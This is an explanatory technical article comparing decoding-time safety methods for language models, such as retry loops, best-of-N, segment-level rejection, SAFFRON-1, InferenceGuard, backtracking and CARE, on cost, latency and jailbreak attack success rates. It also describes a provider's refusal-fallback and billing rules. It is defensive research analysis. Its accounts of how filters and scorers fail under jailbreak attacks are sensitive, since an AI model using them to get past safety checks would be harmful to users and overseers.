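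Some researchers count calls to the models instead of measuring time, but methods that make more calls don't always take longer. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-20 with a method that scores 40 candidates for every token. The token-level method made about twice as many calls per answer (5,248 against 2,580), yet both took just under four hours to produce 100 answers.

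### How many attempts a retry loop makes

A retry loop always makes the first attempt. It makes attempt j only if the j − 1 attempts before it failed, which happens with probability (1 − s)^(j − 1). Adding these probabilities for all N possible attempts gives

expected attempts = 1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N − 1) = [1 − (1 − s)^N] / s

If s is zero, the loop always makes N attempts.

| Pass rate (s) | Expected attempts, cap of 4 | Expected attempts, cap of 16 |
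|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.95 | 4.86 |
| 0.05 | 3.71 | 11.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Best-of-N, any pass rate | 4 | 16 |

At a pass rate of 0.8, raising the cap from 4 to 16 costs almost nothing, because the loop rarely gets that far.

The table gives the monetary cost of a returned answer as a multiple of the cost of one plain answer, assuming that reading the prompt and writing the answer each make up half the cost of a plain answer and that a check adds 6%.

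| | No cache | Prompt cached |
|---|---|---|
| Retry, up to 4 attempts, s = 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Retry, up to 4 attempts, s = 0.2 | 3.13 | 2.15 |
| Best-of-4 | 4.24 | 2.74 |

With a pass/fail filter, best-of-4 and retry-until-pass return the same answers, so the extra money spent on best-of-4 only shortens the wait. If the scorer gives graded scores instead, best-of-4 can also rank its four samples and return the best one.

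### A few prompts can decide the average

Suppose 99% of prompts pass on 99% of attempts and the remaining 1% never pass. With a cap of 16, the first group needs about one attempt each and the second always uses all 16, so the average is

0.99 × 1.01 + 0.01 × 16 = 1.16 attempts per prompt

The hopeless 1% of prompts account for about 14% of all attempts. With a cap of 100, they would account for half.

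This average holds only for that mix of prompts. If an attacker raised the share of hopeless prompts to 30% of traffic, the average would rise to 5.5 attempts. A benchmark of adversarial prompts can have a similar mix, so a retry loop may make several times as many attempts per prompt there as in ordinary use. Best-of-16 would make 16 attempts in either case.

For less extreme mixes, the average number of attempts is 1 plus the sum of the shares of prompts still failing after each attempt before the last one allowed. In the earlier example, where failure rates followed a Beta distribution with an average of 20%, this gives 1.41 attempts with a cap of 4 and 1.89 with a cap of 16. If every prompt had the same 20% failure rate, both averages would be 1.25.

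Later attempts are also less likely to produce an accepted answer. In the Beta example, the fourth attempt produces one accepted answer for every 5 tries, and the sixteenth produces one for every 20. A designer can weigh these extra tries against the value of answering one more prompt, bearing in mind that answers accepted late are more likely to be unsafe.

### Compute and waiting time

Best-of-N can run all its attempts at once, so the user waits for the longest attempt and the scoring. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, note that N hardly affects this wait if there is enough hardware. In their tests, one H100 graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory could hold 120 attempts at once, so Best-of-480 needed four GPUs, or one GPU and four times the wait.

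A retry loop uses less compute than best-of-N but makes its attempts one at a time. Suppose each attempt takes 5 seconds, the pass rate is 0.2 and the cap is 16 attempts. The average wait is 24 seconds, but 3.5% of users wait the full 80 seconds, and most of them get the fallback. Best-of-16, sampled in parallel, would answer everyone in a little over 5 seconds but use more than three times as much compute.

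A system can also make its attempts in small parallel rounds, stop at the first round that contains an accepted answer, and return the first accepted answer in that round, in order. With rounds of four, the average wait in this example falls to 8 seconds and the longest to 20. The average number of attempts rises from 4.9 to 6.6 because some attempts in the last round are unnecessary. This method returns the same answers as the sequential loop, so the size of the rounds affects only the number of attempts and the wait.

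### Why neither strategy suits streaming

Most chat products stream their answers, showing text as the model writes it, so the user can start reading almost immediately. Best-of-N can't do this because it has to score every attempt before choosing one. Retry-until-pass can't either, even when the first attempt passes, because the filter checks the complete text.

A system could stream the first attempt and replace it if the filter rejects it, but by then the user may have read or copied the unsafe part. Developers therefore have to choose between showing the first word quickly and finishing the check before the user sees any of the answer.

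A system can check the answer in pieces, holding back each sentence or block until a filter accepts it. The user then waits for one block at a time instead of the whole answer, but the system shows each block before the rest has been generated. If the last paragraph turns an innocent explanation into dangerous instructions, the system can stop there, but it can't take back the explanation.

### What happens after a provider blocks an answer

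Developers who use a commercial model also have to deal with the provider's own filters. *Refusals and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes one such system. When a safety classifier declines a request, the program receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as cyber or biological harm. The program can therefore tell a safety block from a technical failure, which the developers of *JOBifAI* could not do.

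By default, the refusal stands. Developers can instead ask the service to send the same request to another Claude model, either one that Anthropic recommends for that category or one from their own list of up to three. Some categories have no recommended substitute. If every model on the list declines, the developer receives the last model's refusal.

Retry-until-pass samples the same model again in the hope of a different answer. Anthropic instead switches to a different model, because it sets each model's safeguards according to that model's abilities. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers block a biology request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so could give a malicious user less help.

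Anthropic also assumes that a blocked conversation will probably be blocked again. Its older page, *Streaming refusals*, warns developers that they will keep getting refusals unless they remove or rephrase the turn that caused the first one. Under the newer system, once a conversation has fallen back, the service sends later requests in it straight to the substitute model for about an hour. This avoids paying for attempts that are expected to fail, but it could mislead a researcher who sends one prompt many times with fallbacks switched on, because some of the responses might come from the substitute model. The researcher should check the model name in each response.

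Whether a customer pays for a blocked attempt depends on when the block comes and why:

| When the classifier declines | What Anthropic charges for |
|---|---|
| Before any output, for cyber or general harms | Nothing |
| Before any output, for biology, developing competing AI models, or extracting the model's reasoning | The request, at normal rates |
| Partway through the answer | The prompt and the output already streamed |

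Anthropic says it charges for the second group of refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, this group consisted of the categories in which it measured few false positives. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for attackers, but legitimate users also pay it when the classifier wrongly blocks them. Free refusals still count against the customer's rate limit.

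Falling back to a second model adds to the cost. If reading the prompt and writing the answer each make up half the price, and the classifier stops the first model a quarter of the way through its answer, the customer pays 0.625 times the normal price for the blocked attempt. A full answer from a substitute at the same rates brings the total to 1.625 times the normal price. The substitute also has to build its own cache of the prompt, and Anthropic offers a credit for most models so that the customer doesn't pay for caching twice. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes the same credit for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service. None of these concessions applies when a customer's own filter rejects an answer, because the provider has delivered a complete answer and charges for it.

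If the developer isn't streaming, the service drops the blocked model's partial answer and the substitute model starts afresh. With streaming, the substitute continues from the partial answer, so the procedure is no longer a clean retry.

### Dropping weak attempts early

Best-of-N spends most of its compute on attempts that it will throw away. Sun and colleagues' method, Speculative Rejection, tries to identify these attempts before they are complete. It relies on the fact that an unfinished answer takes up less memory than a finished one, so a GPU can start many more attempts than it could finish:

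1. Start as many attempts as the GPU can hold while they are short.
2. Generate all of them until the memory is nearly full.
3. Score the unfinished answers with an ordinary reward model.
4. Drop a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, for example half.
5. Continue with the rest, repeating steps 2 to 4 whenever memory runs low, and return the finished answer with the highest score.

If the method never drops anything, it is the same as best-of-N.

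To show why this can work, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to a question about hacking into someone's bank account to steal money. They scored each answer after 256 tokens and again at the end. One answer that opened by warning the user never to do this scored 2.92 at the first check and 8.19 at the end. Another, which began to explain how hackers usually operate, scored −1.88 and then −0.50. Dropping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at the first check would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the same answer. In practice this cut-off isn't available in advance, so the 85.5% is the saving from an ideal choice on one prompt.

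In tests on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, Speculative Rejection on one H100 GPU reached scores for which best-of-N needed 16 to 32 H100s, with a similar wait. The base model was Llama-3-8B and the scorer was RM-Mistral-7B. One GPU held 120 attempts, so best-of-N needed 1,920 to 3,840 attempts to reach those scores.

These savings probably don't carry over to best-of-4 or best-of-16, because a single GPU can hold that many attempts from start to finish, so there is little memory pressure for the method to relieve. The comparison may also favour the new method, because Sun and colleagues built an efficient inference system for it but ran best-of-N with a standard software library. They found smaller gains for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose answers were shorter and so went through fewer rounds of rejection. The method would likewise save little on short refusals.

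A higher score from the reward model didn't always mean a better answer. GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from Speculative Rejection and best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120. With Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection won 73.6% of the time and best-of-3,840 won 59.2%. With Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection won 69.4% and best-of-3,840 won 76.1%.

The method depends on partial scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation, but they note that it probably varies between prompts, that an answer can change direction unexpectedly, and that reward models usually learn from complete answers. Small errors also add up over several rounds. If the answer that would score highest when complete has a 95% chance of surviving each of three rounds, the system drops it about 14% of the time. In a safety system, answers that open with a warning and then comply, or open bluntly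 and then refuse, are the most likely to mislead the scorer. A researcher can test for this by scoring the partial text of recorded best-of-N attempts and counting how often the method would have dropped the safest one.

### Accepting or rejecting short segments

A retry loop that rejects an answer for its last sentence also discards everything before it. Checking short segments and redrawing only those that fail avoids this. Suppose an answer has eight segments of 16 tokens, each segment passes 80% of the time, and the answer is acceptable only if all eight pass. A complete attempt passes with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the loop generates an average of 763 tokens per accepted answer. Redrawing failed segments separately would reduce the average to 160. The example assumes that the segments are independent and that a check on one segment is as reliable as a check on the full answer.

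Li and colleagues' method, CARDS, works in this way:

1. The base model writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of the token probabilities. This usually happens at the start of a new idea, so the text so far forms a natural segment. A length limit, such as 32 tokens, stops segments from becoming too long.
2. A reward model scores the prompt together with all the text so far.
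3. If the score reaches a threshold, CARDS keeps the segment. If the score falls short by d, CARDS keeps it with probability exp(−d/β), where β was 0.7 in the experiments. A segment that is 0.7 below the threshold survives 37% of the time.
4. If CARDS rejects the segment, it deletes only that segment and draws another. The threshold rises as the answer gets longer.

Li and colleagues tested CARDS with answers of up to 128 tokens on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. All their experiments could run on a single GPU, either an RTX A6000 or an L40S. The table shows the minutes needed to generate 100 answers.

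| Method | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 234.7 | 236.7 |
| Rejection sampling of whole answers | 224.3 | 176.4 |
| CARDS | 75.8 | 48.4 |

CARDS took 66% to 80% less time than the other two methods. With Llama, though, rejection sampling of whole answers averaged 19.95 attempts, so it almost always reached what appears to be a cap of 20. Even the answers chosen by best-of-20 scored only 7.65 on average, below the 8.5 that CARDS aimed for. With an easier target that 80% of answers pass, a retry loop would generate about 160 tokens per answer, whereas CARDS needed 833 calls to the base model. The measured saving therefore applies to targets that few complete answers reach.

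CARDS, the faster method, didn't make these models safe. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 93% of the time with CARDS, 95% with best-of-20 and 100% with no intervention. The reward model scored general preference, so a high-scoring response wasn't necessarily a refusal.

Li and colleagues also tested whether partial scores predict final ones. With Llama-7B, scores for segments that ended at points of uncertainty correlated more strongly with the final score than scores for fixed-length segments did. But segments of uneven length make it harder to process requests in batches. When a simplified version of CARDS for Mistral used the same boundaries for every request in a batch, the average reward fell from 12.17 with one request at a time to 9.74 with four.

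Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *STARS*, address this by checking every request after a fixed number of tokens, so all requests in a batch reach the check together and none has to wait for another's longer segment. They also argue that a model can be confidently wrong, and that a method that waits for the model to be uncertain then checks too late. They ran batches of 64 requests on one A6000 and counted only the tokens that each method kept.

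| Method | Tokens kept per second | Tokens discarded per rejection | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 210 | – | 50.0% |
| CARDS | 120.5 | 45.2 | 51.5% |
| STARS, checks every 15 tokens | 185 | 15 | 51.2% |
| STARS, checks every 30 tokens | 195 | 30 | 50.8% |

With checks every 15 tokens, STARS was about 54% faster than CARDS, but it's unclear how useful that speed is. STARS kept 185 tokens a second, compared with 210 for plain sampling, so it can't have been rejecting much, and its win rate of 51.2% on 300 prompts is indistinguishable from no improvement. Elsewhere, Quamar and colleagues report that STARS won or tied 60.2% of comparisons for Llama and 64.5% for Mistral, which is hard to reconcile with the figures in the speed test. CARDS also discarded 45.2 tokens per rejection, more than the 32-token limit that Li and colleagues suggest, so the comparison may have used a different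 setting. Quamar and colleagues don't compare STARS with best-of-N.

Fixed segments can end in the middle of a sentence, where Li and colleagues found the scores less reliable. STARS therefore gives up some accuracy in its checks to make better use of the hardware. After 20 failed candidates for one block, it accepts a candidate regardless of its score. Neither method can revise an accepted block, so a bad early block may leave no good way to continue.

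### Why exact rejection sampling becomes infeasible

Retry-until-pass needs about 1/s attempts because it treats all accepted answers alike. A designer may instead want better answers to appear more often in exact proportion to their quality. As in the ideal system behind LARA, the target probability of answer y is then proportional to

p(y) × exp(r(y) / α)

where p(y) is the base model's probability of writing y, r(y) is its reward, and a smaller α means stronger alignment, in the sense of a stronger preference for high rewards. Rejection sampling can produce exactly this distribution. It draws an answer from the base model and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max) / α), where r_max is the highest possible reward.

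Most answers fall short of the maximum reward, and dividing by a small α magnifies the shortfall, which increases the number of attempts needed. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if rewards lie between −B₀ and B₀, the expected number of attempts can be as high as e^(2B), where B = B₀/α. For rewards between −1 and 1, that limit is about 7 attempts at α = 1, 55 at α = 0.5 and 22,000 at α = 0.2. These are worst cases, and the number is much lower when the base model often writes answers near the maximum.

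The method reduces computation by replacing the fixed maximum with a learned baseline. It works on models that build an answer through a series of intermediate states, such as diffusion language models. One learned function estimates the value of each state from the rewards its finished answers are likely to get. Another provides the baseline by estimating how good the next step could plausibly be from the current state. The sampler always accepts a proposed step if its value exceeds the baseline, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(value − baseline).

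Suppose the highest possible value is 5, but from the current state a typical next step has a value of 1 and few exceed 1.5. Exact rejection sampling accepts the typical step with probability exp(1 − 5), or 1.8%. Replacing the maximum with a baseline of 1.5 raises the probability to 61%, but the result is approximate because the sampler treats all steps above the baseline as equally good. A setting called δ limits how often steps exceed the baseline. Lowering δ brings the output closer to the target but requires more samples.

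Madhow and colleagues count queries to the base model relative to a single plain sample. On a toy problem with two clusters of points, where only about one sample in 1,000 received a reward, their method used 5.5 times as many queries as plain sampling, while rejection sampling with the same value estimates used 69 times as many. They also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, by asking for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. Their method matched best-of-2 with 20% to 40% fewer queries. At the strongest setting, it used 1.59 times as many queries as plain sampling, while rejection sampling used 12.6 times as many for a similar reward.

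These figures exclude the compute used to train the value estimates and baselines, which a system would have to spread over many answers. The method also depends on judging unfinished text. The story task partly tests this, because the model can decide late in the process where a sentence ends, and that can change which words count towards the reward. But that task tests only first letters on a single prompt, and the third experiment scored polite sentence completions, so neither shows whether the learned values would predict that an answer is about to become unsafe.

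## How safer decoding methods compare with the two baselines

Methods that intervene during generation can abandon a bad answer early and can reach safe text that the base model would rarely write. But they have to rate unfinished answers, often many times per answer. In published tests, some were less safe than best-of-N at the same compute, while others clearly beat it. The tests used open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now deploy.

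### Why search did worse than best-of-N

Qiu and colleagues compared best-of-N with beam search and tree search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers, tries several next tokens for each, scores the results and keeps the best. Tree search treats possible continuations as branches and can look a few tokens ahead before choosing one. They used Llama 3 8B as the base model and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, as the scorer. They combined harmful requests with a strong jailbreak attack that forces every answer to begin with unsafe text, then let the model write up to 32 tokens.

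With about 90 TFLOP (trillion arithmetic operations) of compute, the attack success rate was around 50% for best-of-N, about 70% for beam search and about 80% for tree search.

The main reason was the compute needed for scoring. Llama Guard 3 1B has about an eighth as many parameters as the base model, so it uses about an eighth as much compute per token. Best-of-N scores each answer once, when it is complete, which adds roughly an eighth to the compute used to write it. Beam search has to score every candidate for the next token. With eight candidates, scoring takes about as much compute as generating the token, and most of the scored candidates never become part of an answer.

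Doubling the number of candidates in beam search from two to four lowered the attack success rate from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised the compute from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Best-of-N reached about 50% with less than a third of that 320 TFLOP. Adding a two-token lookahead to tree search lowered its rate only from 90.6% to 87.5%.

These four rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that this part of the study used about 32 prompts. The gain from looking ahead would then be one prompt, and the gap between best-of-N and beam search at 90 TFLOP would be about six prompts. The methods ranked in the same order in a larger test, described below, so chance probably doesn't explain the ranking.

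Qiu and colleagues' second explanation is that safety questions have no fixed answer. In mathematics, a search can produce several solutions and take a majority vote on the result, but a safe response to a harmful request has no comparable result to vote on. This may explain why search does better in mathematics than in safety, but not why it lost to best-of-N here, because best-of-N didn't use voting either.

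### Rating every next token in one call

SAFFRON-1 keeps the beam search but reduces the computation needed for scoring. An ordinary scorer takes a piece of text and returns one number, so comparing eight possible next tokens requires eight calls. SAFFRON-1's scorer takes the text so far and returns a number for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting how safe the text would be if that token came next. One call therefore covers all the candidates.

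The researchers made this scorer by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 1B. They ran the original classifier on conversations from the HH-RLHF dataset and recorded its rating after each token, which gave them 4 million ratings. The new scorer learned to predict the rating that followed the token actually used in the conversation. If s is the text so far and a is the next token, the training loss is

(predicted rating for a, given s − original rating of s followed by a)²

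The training data includes only one next token at each position, so the researchers never had to rate all the alternatives. Some tokens, including many non-English ones, never appeared in the data. The scorer's predictions for them could be arbitrary, so SAFFRON-1 never selects them. The original ratings ran from about −10 to 10, and most predictions were within one point of them.

During generation, SAFFRON-1 works as follows:

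1. For each unfinished answer, take the most probable next tokens, up to 80% of the total probability. This keeps the text grammatical.
2. Call the scorer once per unfinished answer to rate all of these tokens.
3. Pool the candidates from all the unfinished answers and keep the N with the highest ratings.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete.

Unfinished answers often share their opening words, so the system stores the intermediate results for each shared stretch only once.

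Qiu and colleagues tested the methods on two sets of harmful prompts, giving each method the same average compute as best-of-32. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-32 | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

SAFFRON-1 beat best-of-32 by 11 percentage points on one set and 17 on the other. It needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce the attack success rate to 40%, compared with about 190 TFLOP for the strongest baseline. The shared storage doesn't account for this advantage, because SAFFRON-1 still did much better when best-of-N used it too.

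Best-of-32 did much worse than the pass curve suggests. If every HEx-PHI prompt had the same 89.7% chance of an unsafe answer, and the scorer always picked a safe attempt when there was one, only 3% of attacks would succeed. In the experiment, 58.2% did. Either many prompts almost never produced a safe attempt, or the scorer often ranked an unsafe attempt above the safe ones. To find out which, a researcher could have the judge label all 32 attempts and count the prompts with at least one safe attempt. If most prompts had one, a better scorer would help best-of-N more than a search method would.

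The results don't settle this, and Qiu and colleagues don't name the judge. If the judge was similar to Llama Guard, it would mostly agree with the scorer, and a shortage of safe attempts would be the likelier explanation. SAFFRON-1 could then have done better by building safe answers where none of the 32 complete draws was safe.

Widening the search kept lowering the attack success rate, but each further gain required much more compute. On HEx-PHI, the rate was 82.7% with one unfinished answer, 66.7% with four, 49.7% with 16 and still 33.6% with 64, the widest search reported. Each fourfold increase lowered the rate by about 16 points.

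The 32-token limit also makes the test easier for a method that works token by token, because Rohatgi and colleagues' result about compounding errors applies to long answers. If a method reweights tokens and its ratings favour one kind of continuation by 1% too much at each token, the excess grows to a factor of 1.4 after 32 tokens and about 145 after 500. SAFFRON-1 selects tokens instead of reweighting them, so its errors don't multiply exactly this way, but it can't recover an answer that it has wrongly dropped. The limit also kept the test from measuring whether answers that began safely stayed safe.

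Qiu and colleagues assess usefulness with examples instead of scores. They compare SAFFRON-1 with a model trained specifically to resist the attack. That model began 77% of its answers with the same stock refusal. SAFFRON-1's answers were more varied, and some offered help, such as directing a user in distress to support services. Best-of-N might have produced similar answers, since it also draws on the base model's ordinary outputs.

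Unlike best-of-N, SAFFRON-1 also needs access to the base model's token probabilities. Its scorer works only with models that share its tokenizer.

### Dropping answers that exceed a harm budget

Ji and colleagues gave their best-of-N baselines many more attempts. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a fixed harm budget. A cost model scores the text as it is written, and the system subtracts each new score from the budget. An answer is acceptable if some budget remains at the end.

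Costs can't be negative, so an answer's total cost never falls. For example, if the budget is 10 and the first three blocks of an answer cost 3, 4 and 5, the total is already 12 and the answer has failed. The system can drop it then without losing an answer that would have finished within budget. Speculative Rejection can't guarantee this, because the scores it uses can rise again later. The costs themselves may still be wrong.

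InferenceGuard builds on a block-by-block search that Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023. It generates N continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter, extends those by another 32 tokens, and repeats. If a block were as long as the whole answer, this would be best-of-N. Shorter blocks let the system put more of its compute into promising answers, but it has to choose between answers before they are complete.

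A small neural network, called a critic, helps with that choice. It uses the base model's internal state to predict whether the answer will finish within budget and how helpful it will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five scored answers to each training prompt. If every continuation in a round fails, the system tries once more and avoids the tokens that the failed continuations used at the same positions. Unlike the attempts in a retry loop, this second try depends on the earlier failures.

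The researchers adapted best-of-N to safety in two ways. One version subtracted five times the harm score from the helpfulness score. The other used the same budget rule as InferenceGuard. They ran best-of-N with 100, 200 and 500 attempts, and InferenceGuard with N set to 128 and 512.

At the largest settings, InferenceGuard and best-of-N generated similar amounts of text. InferenceGuard's four rounds of 512 continuations, with 32 tokens each, come to about 65,500 tokens, while best-of-N's 500 complete answers of 128 tokens come to 64,000. InferenceGuard can generate up to twice as much when rounds fail, but the comparison is still much more favorable to best-of-N than one with four or ten attempts would be.

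On test prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, InferenceGuard had the highest safety rates in the study for both models. It kept 91.04% of answers within budget with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Best-of-N and beam search came next when they used the budget rule. Ji and colleagues attribute best-of-N's lower safety to its inability to use the costs of unfinished text.

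The weighted versions did worse. They did not reliably keep answers within budget, and they gave up helpfulness on answers that were already safe. For example, suppose one answer has a helpfulness score of 8 and a harm cost of 2, and another has a helpfulness score of 5 and a harm cost of 1. Both are well within a budget of 10, so the budget rule picks the first because it is more helpful. With a harm weight of 5, the weighted score is −2 for the first and 0 for the second, so the weighted version picks the second. Ji and colleagues used the same weight for every baseline. A different weight might have narrowed the gap, but no single weight guarantees that every answer stays within budget.

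The same cost model guided InferenceGuard's search and decided whether its final answers were safe, so the 91.04% measures how often InferenceGuard satisfied that model. Because of this overlap, best-of-N under the budget rule fails only if every attempt goes over budget. InferenceGuard's lead on safety therefore came from prompts on which a large batch of complete attempts contained no acceptable answer.

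Ji and colleagues also prove that their approach is safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. The proof assigns an infinite penalty to any answer that goes over budget, so if the average penalty is finite, over-budget answers must have a probability of zero. This holds only for an ideal system that chooses tokens optimally, and only if staying within budget is possible. The practical version uses a large finite penalty, an imperfect critic and a limited number of continuations, and about 9% of its answers with Alpaca-7B went over budget.

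### A trained reset against the safer of two draws

SAFFRON-1 and InferenceGuard leave the base model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their backtracking models to produce a reset token when an answer starts badly.

The model learned to reset in two training stages. The first showed it unsafe openings followed by a reset and a safe answer. The second used pairs of answers to train it to prefer resetting after an unsafe opening and to avoid resetting after a safe one. Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which raised the Llama model's reset rate on safety prompts from 0.2% to 49.9%.

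Zhang and colleagues found that one answer from the backtracking model was unsafe less often than the safer of two answers from the baseline, for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, at a temperature of 1. The Gemma result is surprising at first sight. The baseline gave an unsafe answer 25.2% of the time, so two independent draws should both be unsafe only 6.4% of the time (0.252²), which is lower than the backtracking model's 7.6%.

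Llama Guard 2 was both the selector and the judge, so whenever the judge rated one of the two answers safe, the selector would have picked it. Selector mistakes therefore can't explain the difference, and both answers must have been unsafe more than 6.4% of the time.

This happens when failures are even modestly concentrated on certain prompts. The overall unsafe rate exceeds 7.6% if the second draw is unsafe more than 30% of the time when the first was, compared with 25.2% on average.

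The ten-draw results from the same study give a rough estimate of the actual rate. The table is based on the assumption that unsafe rates follow a Beta distribution across prompts, which is fitted to the share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer in ten draws.

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one draw | 25.2% | 14.4% |
| Safer of two, if prompts were alike | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Safer of two, estimated from ten draws | 9.5% | 3.2% |
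| Backtracking, one draw | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| Safest of three, estimated from ten draws | 4.4% | 1.0% |

The estimates agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding for both models. They also suggest that a single answer from the backtracking model would probably have been safer than the safest of two baseline answers, but less safe than the safest of three. The estimates depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, so they cannot replace the measured rates.

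The difference in efficiency may also be small. Zhang and colleagues describe drawing two answers as much less efficient than backtracking, which is true if the system always draws both. But with a pass/fail filter, a retry loop is as safe as always drawing two answers, and it draws the second only when the first fails, which would happen on 14.4% of these prompts for the Llama model. Backtracking reduced the number of useful tokens per second by about 12% on the same prompts, because the system discards everything before a reset. The retry loop also has to run a filter on every answer, which backtracking doesn't need.

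Backtracking still has one clear advantage for conversations, its short delay. It made users wait about one second longer for the first useful token, while a retry loop can't stream its answers. Developers can also make the model reset less often by lowering the logit of the reset token. A small reduction removed most of the delay at a similar level of safety, but a large one doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

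After a reset, a backtracking model also still has its unsafe opening in context and has learned to follow the reset with something safe, whereas a retry loop starts again from the prompt alone. Zhang and colleagues found that answers after a reset were almost always safe. On a difficult prompt, the second try is therefore much more likely to pass than a fresh draw.

The comparison with repeated sampling matters most under attack, when a fresh draw is less likely to be safe. Zhang and colleagues tried four jailbreak attacks, which succeeded 50% to 85% of the time against models without backtracking. At best, backtracking lowered the attack success rate from 85.0% to 2.6%, for Llama. Repeated sampling would need about 23 attempts to match that, even if all prompts were equally easy to attack and the filter never made a mistake. At worst, backtracking lowered the rate from 82.0% to 60.0%, for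 Gemma, which three attempts would beat under the same assumptions. The study didn't test repeated sampling under these attacks, so the number of attempts actually needed is unknown.

Llama Guard 2, which judged the models' outputs, also helped choose the training examples for all of them. The baselines shared most of this benefit, but only the backtracking models learned from the openings that Llama Guard 2 had marked as unsafe. Judging the outputs with a different model would show how much of the backtracking models' lead depends on this.

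### Steering only after the filter objects

Some methods change the token probabilities throughout an answer. One example is contrastive decoding, which runs a second, deliberately unsafe model alongside the base model and subtracts its logits:

new logit = base model's logit − α × unsafe model's logit

where α sets the strength. Say the base model gives "Sorry" a logit of 2 and "Sure" a logit of 1, while the unsafe model gives them 0 and 3. With α at 0.5, the new logits are 2 and −0.5, and the probability of "Sorry" relative to "Sure" rises from 73% to 92%.

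The subtraction also affects harmless words. If both models give "the" a high logit, subtracting one logit from the other removes most of the word's advantage. At α = 1, a word with equally high logits in both models ends up with the same final logit as a word with equally low logits in both.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) tested contrastive decoding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Without any intervention, 12.28% of answers were harmful. Full-strength contrastive decoding lowered this to 6.55%, but it also sharply reduced answer quality, measured as how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to its own.

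CARE applies such methods only when they seem necessary. It holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer before showing them to the user, and a guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard model flags a problem, CARE erases the buffer and regenerates it with the chosen intervention, up to five times. The table compares constant steering with steering only after the guard model flags a problem. It also includes ARGS, which raises the logits of tokens that the guard model rates as safe.

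| Method, at full strength | Harmful, steering throughout | Harmful, steering after a rollback | Quality, steering throughout | Quality, steering after a rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | 6.55% | 4.57% | 0.01 | 49.63 |
| ARGS | 11.59% | 6.59% | 53.12 | 56.20 |

Both methods were safer and preserved far more quality when they intervened only after a warning. Retry-until-pass has the same kind of advantage, because it leaves alone any answer that the filter accepts. The table is good evidence against steering every token, but it doesn't show that rollback is better than an ordinary retry loop.

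### Redrawing the end of an answer

CARE's simplest intervention works much like a retry loop. It erases the buffer and redraws those tokens with the same settings. Hu and colleagues found that this lowered the share of harmful answers only from 12.28% to 10.06%. A single redraw with no further checks lowered it to 10.72%, so the extra attempts reduced it by only another 0.66 percentage points.

Redrawing only the end of an answer keeps its beginning, which can affect whether the new answer is safe. For example, a base model might open its answer to a prompt with a refusal 70% of the time and then stay safe. The other 30% of the time it opens by agreeing to help, and 95% of those answers become unsafe. Redrawing the whole answer would then give an unsafe result 28.5% of the time, compared with 95% if the redraw kept an opening that agreed to help.

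A failed attempt must have opened by agreeing to the request. If the system keeps that opening and redraws the rest, each try has only a 5% chance of passing, and five tries rescue 23% of the failures. If it redraws the whole answer, the model may well open with a refusal, so each try has a 71.5% chance of passing, and five tries rescue 99.8%.

CARE's results resemble the case where the opening stays. Plain redrawing replaced about 18% of the harmful answers with ones that passed, which is the rate expected from five independent tries that each pass about 4% of the time. The sampling settings may have lowered this rate. The base model ran at a temperature of 0.7 and chose only among the more probable tokens, so its redraws would often have been similar.

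Keeping the opening makes more sense when the problem appears late in an otherwise good answer. The system can then keep most of the text, as CARDS and STARS do when they redraw a single segment. Another reason to keep the opening in CARE is that the user has already read everything before the buffer.

### Adding a self-criticism

If the surviving text makes an unsafe answer more likely, adding new text can counteract this. CARE's main intervention asks the model to criticise what it has just written, beginning with an apology. The system puts this criticism into the empty buffer, and the model continues from there.

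Hu and colleagues tested the instruction and the apology separately. The last column shows the average number of tokens users waited for because of the buffer and any rollbacks.

| Intervention after a rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Waiting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw with the same settings | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Start with a fixed apology | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.24 |
| Ask for a self-criticism | 5.79% | 54.72 | 58.26 |
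| Ask for a self-criticism that starts with the apology | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

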